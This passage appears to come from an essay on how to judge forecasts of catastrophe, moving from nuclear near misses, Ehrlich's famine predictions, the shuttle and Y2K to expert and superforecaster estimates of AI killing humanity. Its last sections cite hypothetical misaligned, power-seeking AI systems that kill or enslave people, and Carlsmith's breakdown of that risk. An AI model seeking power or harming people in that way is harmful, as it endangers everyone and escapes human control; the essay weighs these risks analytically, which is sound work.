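The false-alarm data that Barrett and colleagues used are a better test of the safeguards because they include the uneventful cases. From 1977 to 1983, American officers held 999 routine conferences about possible missile launches. Six alarms went on to a threat conference, and none reached the president. The first filter clearly works well. The second is harder to judge, because six stops out of six are consistent, at the 95% level, with a filter that lets through as many as 39% of alarms. The evidence is weakest for the last filter, a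 leader's decision not to launch, where a failure would mean war. The only known test of that filter is Yeltsin's decision in 1995.

A different objection applies to both readings. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war, since historians still disagree about what caused the First World War. Perhaps no leader ever wanted to fight, so neither luck nor safeguards mattered much. Sherwin thinks this reluctance was the main reason the missile crisis ended peacefully, although he also thinks luck played a large part.

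### How people read near misses

Psychologists have found that people tend to interpret near misses in ways that support what they already think. In *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (1991), Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of a technology the same description of a breakdown that had not ended in disaster. Supporters focused on the safeguards that had worked, while opponents focused on the breakdown itself. Both groups tended to become more confident in their original view.

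People can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same near miss if they started with different beliefs about false alarms. Someone who already knew that false alarms were common learns mainly that officers caught another one and should worry less, while someone who thought they never happened should worry more. But supporters of nuclear deterrence are probably more likely than opponents to have assumed that the warning system was reliable, so a breakdown should surprise them more. If supporters are the ones who feel reassured, bias is a more likely explanation than their earlier beliefs.

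Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied whether people treat a near miss as a success or a failure. In an experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students and employees of NASA or its contractors read about a manager who, under time pressure, had not investigated a possible flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded without trouble, and in another the flaw ruined it. In a third the flaw caused a problem, but the craft could still collect data because it happened to be facing the right way relative to the sun. Participants rated the manager in the third version about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and well above the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

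This is the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in judgments of surgeons, and it could make officials complacent after a false alarm. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him.

Dillon and Tinsley's later work on hurricanes suggests that the way an event is described also affects how people respond to it. People who thought of a past storm as one that had missed them were less inclined to protect themselves from the next, but this changed when the description stressed how close the storm had come to causing harm. "NORAD staff identified a computer fault" and "bomber crews started their engines because of a computer fault" are both true of 3 June 1980, but they probably give readers different ideas of the risk.

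Detail can also push estimates too high. Tetlock and Lebow asked specialists how likely the Cuban missile crisis had been to end in more violence. Some judged all the violent endings together, while others first considered separate kinds, such as local or worldwide fighting and conventional or nuclear war. The second group gave violence a higher total probability. The effect was stronger among specialists who were less attached to settled explanations.

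A long list of close calls may raise people's estimates of the chance of war, since each one makes another path to war easy to imagine. A list of the reasons each incident stopped would probably lower them. People who recall more close calls also tend to give higher chances of war, as they did in Tetlock's 1997 survey, but these possible effects make that pattern hard to interpret.

### Whether later discoveries vindicate Kennedy

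The discovery of the nuclear torpedoes and the tactical weapons in Cuba has made Kennedy's estimate look more reasonable, although he knew about neither. Bundy's figure now looks the least plausible. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that Soviet troops would almost surely have used nuclear weapons against an invasion. If "almost surely" means 90%, the risk of nuclear war from an invasion alone would exceed Bundy's 1% unless the chance of an invasion was about 1.1% or less. So low a chance is hard to believe, since American forces had planned an invasion and many of Kennedy's advisers were pressing for one.

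The tactical weapons in Cuba lend less support to Kennedy's estimate, because it seems to have been about war of any kind. They made it more likely that an invasion would turn nuclear, but not that Kennedy would order one. Hellman also marks down the low estimates because Bundy and Dillon lacked important facts, yet he keeps Kennedy's estimate even though Kennedy lacked the same facts.

Historians have also found reassuring facts. Soviet leaders told Pliyev not to use his nuclear weapons. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack any missile site that shot down a U-2, but he held back when one did. He also made the secret deal over the missiles in Turkey, which many of his advisers did not know about. An adviser who learned both the alarming and the reassuring facts might think an invasion was more likely to go nuclear but less likely to happen. People who cite the archives in support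 of Kennedy's odds usually mention only the alarming ones.

Kennedy's behaviour is another reason for doubt. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, finds it sobering that a president would begin a confrontation he believed was so risky, and notes that some estimates put the possible death toll above 200 million. A one-in-three chance of that is about 67 million expected deaths. Kennedy accepted the danger to remove missiles that McNamara thought made no difference to the strategic balance. Either he thought leaving them would be even more dangerous, or he had a smaller war in mind, or the odds expressed his fear more than his considered belief.

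Kennedy gets no credit for weapons he didn't know about, even if they made his estimate more accurate. He may deserve some if he raised his estimate because he expected someone to misunderstand or exceed an order, since B-59 and the unauthorised attack on the U-2 are the sort of events he would have been allowing for. Nye's account of Kennedy's fear of losing control fits this explanation, but Kennedy left no breakdown of his odds that would confirm it.

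### Secrecy and the choice of incidents

Nobody has a complete list of near misses. The commanders of the Soviet submarines kept the B-59 incident quiet for almost 40 years and left it out of the report they drafted for Moscow in December 1962. Arkhipov objected when a journalist revealed it, because he saw the story as part of an effort to discredit the Soviet military. NORAD stopped publishing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues had to assume that figures from 1977 to 1983 still applied in 2013. Much less is public about false alarms in China, India or Pakistan.

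Hidden near misses don't necessarily make the true risk higher than it looks, because they too ended without nuclear war, which nobody could have hidden. More incidents mean that trouble started more often, but also that people stopped it more often. Suppose there were ten known near misses. The average chance of war in each would have to be above 26% to make the peaceful record less than 5% likely. If there were also a hundred secret ones, an average chance above 2.7% would be enough. A newly declassified incident is alarming only if its details show that it was closer to war than we would have expected.

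The people who compile lists of near misses also decide what to include. Graves counted two incidents, Tertrais examined 49 and Baum and colleagues listed 60. A longer list usually contains milder cases, so its length is a poor measure of the danger. Baum and colleagues' list includes 59 incidents that did not involve an actual nuclear war. If each had been as dangerous as Kennedy thought the missile crisis was, even on his lower figure, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would have been about one in 24 billion. Most of them must have been much less dangerous than that.

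## Other warnings that did not come true

Experts have predicted many disasters besides nuclear war. Pooling those warnings could provide the long record of outcomes that nuclear war lacks, as long as somebody collects them without regard to how they turned out. The warnings must also be clear enough to check, and people have argued about what happened even when the warnings were clearest.

### Famine, nuclear terrorism and disease

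The biologist Paul Ehrlich made one of the boldest predictions. In a 1967 article, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*, he wrote that "Sometime between 1970 and 1985, the world will undergo vast famines" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death. His 1968 book, *The Population Bomb*, set an earlier deadline, the end of the 1970s. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) quotes its claim that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

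The hundreds of millions of deaths Ehrlich forecast would have been at least one in twenty of the world's people. Famines in the 1970s, including those in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, probably killed a few million. Ehrlich had also said that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, but it fell. If his wording meant 99%, he gave the actual outcome a 1% chance, while anyone who had said 10% gave it a 90% chance. Unlike C. P. Snow, Ehrlich attached no condition that might keep the forecast from counting as wrong.

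People still argue about Paul Ehrlich's record. Washington Free Beacon's *Insect-ifying Humanity* goes too far in saying that there were no mass famines in the 1970s, since it also blames the Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, for a deadly hunger crisis. On the other side, World Hunger Education Service's *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* complains that obituaries ignored the hundreds of millions of people "affected" by famine in recent decades, but Ehrlich had predicted deaths. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) rightly objects to a newspaper calling him merely "premature", since a forecast with a deadline is wrong if the event hasn't happened by then. Demsas (2026) was still attacking his reputation in December, in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, after a scientific journal published a tribute calling him a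 "visionary".

According to Population Connection, Ehrlich admitted that the book's assumptions about agriculture were wrong, but blamed the Green Revolution, a jump in crop yields that he said could not have been foreseen. This excuse is weak because William Gaud, an American aid official, had already named the Green Revolution in March 1968, and the book came out that May, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

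Graham Allison made a more cautious prediction in his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, judging that "on the current path" a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next decade was more likely than not. No attack occurred. If he meant 51%, his Brier score is 0.26, and the outcome favours even a forecast of zero over his by only 2 to 1. The median expert in Senator Lugar's 2005 survey gave a nuclear attack anywhere in the world only a 20% chance over ten years, so the outcome favours that estimate over Allison's by at least 1.6 to 1.

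Nobody disputes the outcome, but it is unclear whether the world stayed on Allison's "current path". Governments removed highly enriched uranium, which terrorists could use to make a bomb, from more than a dozen countries in the years after his book. He returned to the question in a 2018 article titled *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?*

The astronomer Martin Rees bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020, and Steven Pinker later took the other side. Covid-19 caused well over a million casualties in 2020, so Rees was right if the virus escaped from a laboratory, but not if it spread naturally from animals. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin.

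An even bet shows only that Rees thought the chance was above 50%. A forecast of exactly 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25 wherever the virus came from. A forecast of 70% would get 0.09 if the virus came from a laboratory and 0.49 if it did not.

### The space shuttle

People have also underestimated the risk of disasters that then happened. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

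NASA lost Challenger on the 25th shuttle flight. The first 24 flights had all returned safely, which favoured the managers' estimate over the engineers' by about 1.3 to 1. The loss of Challenger favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Before the accident, the managers would have scored slightly better than the engineers. But the engineers' estimate gave a 79% chance of 24 safe flights, so those flights did not refute it. There were eventually enough shuttle flights to settle the dispute, unlike years without nuclear war.

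### The argument from past false alarms

A list of failed warnings can't give a false-alarm rate, the share of warnings that turn out to be wrong, because it leaves out the warnings that came true. Suppose a critic lists 50 failed warnings. If another ten came true, the false-alarm rate is 83%, but if another 450 came true, it is 10%. Many people still use failed warnings as a reason to dismiss new ones.

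Warnings would still be useful even if most were false alarms. If disaster follows one warning in ten, but only one in a thousand similar situations without a warning, then hearing a warning should raise our estimate of the risk a hundredfold.

A better version of the argument is about why people believe warnings. In April 2026 Ben Landau-Taylor described a succession of technological fears in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium. After the First World War, many people feared that war with ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Later generations feared worldwide radioactive fallout, mass starvation, exhausted resources and deadly pollution. He thinks intellectuals typically begin with a disaster that is possible in principle, then claim without justification that it will happen soon. Activists and journalists drop the caveats, and most people lose interest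 after 20 or 30 years. He sees the same process in current fears of AI.

If Landau-Taylor is right, the popularity of a warning is weak evidence that it is true. Suppose a real danger has a 90% chance of causing widespread alarm and an imaginary one has a 60% chance. Widespread alarm is then only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. If imaginary dangers caused such alarm only 10% of the time, it would be 9 times as likely. A history of false alarms is therefore a good reason to give popular fear less weight, but it doesn't refute a technical argument that a danger is real. Landau-Taylor agrees that each prediction needs its own evaluation.

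His history is less one-sided than he suggests. People in the 1930s feared another industrial war, and one soon followed that by his own estimate killed about 7% of Europe's population. He is right that it did not end civilisation, but it would be strange to count their fear as simply a false alarm. He also describes how wealthy countries required factories to install pollution-control equipment, and a warning that leads people to solve a problem is different from a warning about a problem that never existed.

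Scott Alexander attacked a cruder version of the argument on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Some people argue that because earlier generations worried mistakenly about coffee, worries about AI are also mistaken. Alexander compares this to reasoning that because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish. He grants that the coffee example may be meant as a reminder of many other false panics, but says the argument would then have to show that false panics are more common than neglected dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. He doubts that anyone has shown this.

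Alexander also points out that if someone went looking for a false alarm, finding one tells us almost nothing, because we already knew there had been some. An example drawn at random from all past warnings would tell us slightly more. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that experts can be wrong to call something impossible, but not how often they are.

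Alexander's objection works against anyone who argues directly from a few failed warnings to a new case. It is less effective against Landau-Taylor, who tries to explain how false alarms spread. Testing that explanation would require checking whether warnings about real dangers spread differently.

Some warnings on the usual lists were also partly right. The blogger algon33 points out that coffee houses did help revolutionaries to organise and machines did put textile workers out of work, but thinks these changes were worth it overall. A critic who scores such a warning as false may be judging whether the change did more good than harm, rather than whether the predicted harm happened.

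### Samples that include true warnings

A fair sample would start with a source that recorded warnings before anyone knew how they would turn out, and it would include every warning that met a fixed standard. Researchers would need the event, deadline, stated probability and any conditions for each warning, and they would have to count a prediction repeated by ten people as one case. Open Philanthropy adds that researchers need a simple baseline, such as the existing trend continuing, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a correct forecast was difficult. To measure how many dangers went unnoticed, they would need a separate list of disasters, including those nobody predicted.

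The closest thing to such a sample may be in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University. Mazur examined 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971, all listed in 1977 by another researcher, Edward Lawless. Using what scientists had learned since, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* names asbestos, thalidomide, DDT and the flavouring MSG among his cases.

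Mazur's false-alarm rate is 42%, but with only 31 cases the 95% range runs from about 25% to 60%. He found that warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen campaigners. There were exceptions, such as Rachel Carson, who warned about DDT as a journalist and citizen. Heavy publicity made no difference to how often warnings were true.

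This sample is much fairer than a collection of famous failures, but it can't give a false-alarm rate for predictions of catastrophe. Lawless chose controversies, so his list leaves out warnings that the public ignored. Mazur also judged warnings by whether the hazard was real, which is an easier standard to meet than whether it killed a predicted number of people by a predicted date.

Hansen and Tickner reached a very different figure in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* because they asked a different question. They examined 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a harmless activity, and agreed with the critics on only four, which involved swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

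Four out of 88 is not a false-alarm rate for warnings, because the list included only cases that somebody had already called false alarms. Hansen and Tickner also counted a case only if a regulator had acted and there was later high confidence that the danger did not exist. They therefore left out the plainly false warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism, since no government stopped the vaccinations.

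Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the study's criteria were also too generous to the people who raised alarms. He says that in the original version, the researchers sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as the true level of risk. By that standard, a danger that did not exist could count as real. His criticism is a good reason to distrust the figure of four, but he doesn't offer a better figure.

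### Warnings that change the outcome

Some warnings fail because people act on them. A forecaster who says what will happen under present policy is making a different claim from one who also predicts how people will respond. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody acts and a 4% chance if governments take precautions. If the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that they will, her overall forecast should be

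0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 4% = 18%

She can consistently believe both the 60% and the 18%. If she announces only the 60%, and governments then prevent the disaster, a critic who ignores the condition will give her a Brier score of 0.36 instead of 0.03. The RAND panel avoided this problem in 1964 by estimating the chance of war both with and without its preventive measures.

*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) revisits an extreme example of a forecast that assumes nothing will change. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past population growth, and it reached infinity on that date. The day passed with just over 8 billion people alive. An infinite population is impossible, so the calculation could show only that the trend had to end, not how.

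An announcement can also affect its own chance of coming true. In the same example, suppose governments act with a probability equal to whatever chance of disaster the forecaster announces. If she says 60%, the true chance falls to about 26%. If she says 26%, fewer governments act and it rises to about 45%. The only announcement that matches the resulting risk is

q = (1 − q) × 60% + q × 4%

which gives 38%. A forecaster who wants to be accurate should say 38%, but announcing 60% makes the world safer. She can avoid the conflict by saying that the chance is 60% if nobody acts, and giving a separate estimate of whether anyone will.

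The fair way to score a conditional forecast is to treat it as a bet that is off if the condition fails. The forecaster has to say beforehand which actions would cancel the bet. Otherwise, after ten years, someone in Allison's position could always find some change in policy and say the world had left the current path.

"We prevented it" is a legitimate reply to a critic, but it doesn't show that the warning was right. If the danger was real and precautions reduced it to 4%, the chance of no disaster was 96%, compared with 100% if there was never any danger. The absence of disaster then favours the sceptic by only 1.04 to 1. Evidence that prevention worked has to come from elsewhere, such as places that took fewer precautions or measurements of the danger itself. For example, after governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the chemicals that destroy ozone, scientists measured those chemicals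 declining in the air, and the ozone hole stopped growing.

In 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. Scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Hansen and Tickner report that about 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme over a rare neurological disease. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, so vaccinating a fifth of the people in one country is not a plausible explanation for its absence. The lack of an epidemic doesn't make Ford's decision unreasonable, since in the scientists' experience a new strain had always led to a major epidemic.

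### The year-2000 bug

The year-2000 bug, or Y2K, is a better test because countries prepared for it so differently. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might read 2000 as 1900. In early 1999, the Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported a forecast that half of Japan's companies and 15% of American ones would suffer a "mission-critical failure". That September, a US Senate committee was particularly concerned about China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*.

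Some computers failed on 1 January 2000, but nothing serious followed. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists late Medicare payments, a degraded spy satellite system and an outage at Hong Kong's futures exchange. The records are incomplete, since 32 countries officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had found some there. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said that many people abroad were embarrassed and kept quiet, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. They could have hidden many small faults, but probably not a national power cut.

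The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for Y2K, and Britain an estimated £20 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*. The economist John Quiggin argues that most of this kind of spending was wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he points out that Italy's national Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had serious failures. He rejects the explanation that these places depended less on computers, because Italy used them everywhere and countries with older machines should have had more trouble.

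The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work between governments, replies that spending is a poor measure of preparation. Its index of spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems, ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a gap of 159 to 1. But in 1996 experts expected repairs to cost $1 to $2 per line of business code, and by the end automated tools had reduced this to a few cents. If a late starter paid 3 cents instead of $1.50, it could do the same work for a fiftieth of the money, and the gap in work done would be only about 3 to 1.

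This is a serious objection to Quiggin's comparison. Somebody had to start early and develop the tools, but the objection also suggests that many organisations could have saved money by waiting. Multinational companies also helped countries that had spent little. Cult Education Institute's *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a reposted press report, says that Motorola paid for support that kept paging and radio networks in Italy running over the New Year.

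But most of these explanations came afterwards. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising". Suppose people who thought the bug was extremely dangerous had given a 70% chance of serious failures in at least one badly prepared country, and sceptics had given 5%. The calm would then be evidence for the sceptics' view by about 3 to 1. Learning later that those countries were better prepared than they looked should weaken that conclusion but not erase it, because the forecast was partly wrong about how prepared they were.

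Other evidence depends less on how much each country spent. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3% of the microchips built into lifts, power stations and other equipment would fail, but tests in the last months of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. The original estimate was at least 2,000 times too high, and repair work cannot explain an error that large.

Quiggin also thinks 1999 should have reassured people. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur that year, partly because many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, but nobody reported a failure in a critical system. Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. Zero is reasonable as a single guess, but the evidence is less conclusive than he makes it sound. By the rule of three, seeing no failures in 1999 is consistent with an expected number as high as three for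 that year, which would imply five or six in 2000.

The Y2K bug was real in ordinary software. In surveys before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, nearly all of which the public never noticed. A software engineer commenting on *Y2K*, a later post by Quiggin, recalled finding faults that would have affected a company testing medical samples for millions of patients. When engineers set a system's clock forward, watch it fail and then repair it, they have good evidence that they prevented a failure. But the surveys also suggest that most faults were easy to fix after they appeared.

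It is convincing that the repairs prevented failures in particular payroll, banking and hospital systems, but not that they prevented the collapse of modern society. It is hard to say how much damage they prevented between those extremes. Quiggin had publicly doubted the danger before 2000, and the officials who defended the spending had organised it, so neither side was neutral. Quiggin notes that managers who paid for repairs could credit them if nothing happened, while managers who refused risked blame and lawsuits if anything did. Hardly anyone had a reason to find out whether the money was well spent, and he says that no government has ever seriously evaluated the spending.

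## Judging people who forecast catastrophe from AI

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He also admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person (Fortune, 2026).

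Other researchers have given similar figures. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford (2026) quotes him in *The problem with P(doom)*, which takes its title from the usual nickname for these numbers. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes a November forecast by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, which covers a broader event with a much shorter deadline. He gave "maybe 20%" to misaligned AI stopping people from living normally within a year, because they were dead or enslaved or because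 of things like wars and bioweapons.

Surveys mostly give lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers their answers from May and June 2026. The institute also collects forecasts from four leading AI models, and introduced these forecasts in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers.

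| Who and when | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Above 10% |
| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Misaligned AI ends normal life | 1 year | "Maybe 20%" |
| Panel's experts, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | Median 0.3%; 2%; 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | Median 0.47%; 6%; 12.3% |
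| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or something similarly bad | Varied with the question | Median about 5% |

Hubinger and the panel's median expert clearly disagree. Interpolating between the panel's figures for 2030 and 2050 gives a probability of about 0.8% by September 2036. Hubinger's estimate is at least twelve times as high, even though he was forecasting a far more extreme event.

The 272 experts in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study seem closer to Hubinger. They thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so we can infer little about extinction from their estimates.

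Estimates also depend on which experts are asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least worried. This may be because studying the arguments persuades people, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

### What ten safe years would show

Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance over ten years and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives the decade, the outcome favours the second forecaster by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally should now be 52% confident in the lower estimate.

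Years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence if the danger comes late. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that Hubinger calls the risk from existing models "low" and worries about future systems that could improve themselves. Suppose both forecasters put only a tenth of their ten-year risk in the first three years. Three safe years then favour the lower estimate by only 1.01 to 1, and the forecaster who began at 10% should still give 9.1% to the remaining seven years. If she had assumed constant risk, she should now give 7.1%. It would therefore help if forecasters said how their risk was spread over the period.

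Shlegeris's forecast will provide more evidence much sooner. If the year passes normally, the outcome will favour someone who had said 1% over him by about 1.24 to 1. If he repeated his 20% forecast every year and each year passed normally, the ratio would take 15 years to reach 20 to 1. People may still dispute the result, because somebody would have to decide whether misaligned AI had caused a particular war.

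A further problem with Hubinger's forecast is that nobody will be left to score it if AI kills everyone. No one will ever record a score for this question that favours him over a less worried colleague, whatever one thinks of the anthropic shadow. Judging him fairly therefore requires evidence from other questions.

### The tournament of 2022

The best collection of such questions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with a team from their own group, and later joined a mixed team and forecast again. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations because it wanted to know whether either group could persuade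 the other.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed anyone's view, and that the two groups disagreed especially strongly about AI in the long run. The researcher Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the medians.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
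| AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. If AI hasn't caused extinction by 2100, that outcome will have been only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' median forecast as under the experts'.

The experts were not a random sample. According to readers' comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Readers also commented that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. People who think AI may end the world have more reason to spend months arguing about it, so the experts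 who stayed were probably more worried about AI than their profession as a whole.

Participants who estimated a high risk from AI also tended to estimate high risks from nuclear war and pandemics. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from different views of how fragile civilisation is, or from temperament, and better information about AI might not resolve that part.

### The first scores

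By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists four questions on which AI did much better than most participants expected. Three were about scores on standard tests, and the fourth was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

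| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The same advances in AI improved all four results, so multiplying their likelihood ratios gives a figure that is far too high, 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. Treating the four results as a single outcome gives between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, which is still much stronger evidence than ten years without extinction would be.

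The experts did not do better overall, though. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. On some questions about green technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect rapid progress in whatever they study, and that expectation was right for AI but not for carbon removal.

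Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Both had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The institute also found no relationship between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so neither the worried nor the unworried can claim that their record makes their risk estimates more credible. This does not show that the two groups' estimates are equally good. Few of the 38 questions had much to do with how AI might cause a catastrophe, and Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future. If the two groups agree about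 the next three years, their accuracy over those years cannot show whose long-term estimates are better.

Risk estimates also combine two different claims, that very capable AI will arrive and that it will then do great harm. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated them in an estimate that Hadshar lists. He gave a 65% chance that it would become possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems capable of advanced planning, and an 80% chance that people would then have strong incentives to build and use them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways. Finally, he gave a 65% chance that some of these systems would seek power and do enormous damage. Multiplying the four gives

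0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.14

The surprises about AI progress mainly affect the first number. Raising it to 100% and leaving the other three unchanged would increase the result to 21%. A sceptic who had mostly doubted that such systems would arrive should change their estimate more than Carlsmith should, while one who thought they would arrive but be easy to control should hardly change it.

### Progress since the tournament

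AI has continued to surprise forecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, who takes part in the institute's panel, compares forecasts with results. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

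The errors went in both directions. Todd found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue.

The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon surpasses humans and may then kill nearly everyone. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. This should earn its writers some credit on how fast AI develops, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will then kill people, which is the part most people doubt.

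Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found in spring 2026 that superforecasters' expectations of AI's impact by 2040 had risen about twice as much over nine months as experts' had. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. Even these newer forecasts may be too cautious. The panel's median forecasts were that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert between 3 and 4 hours. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

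### Intermediate events

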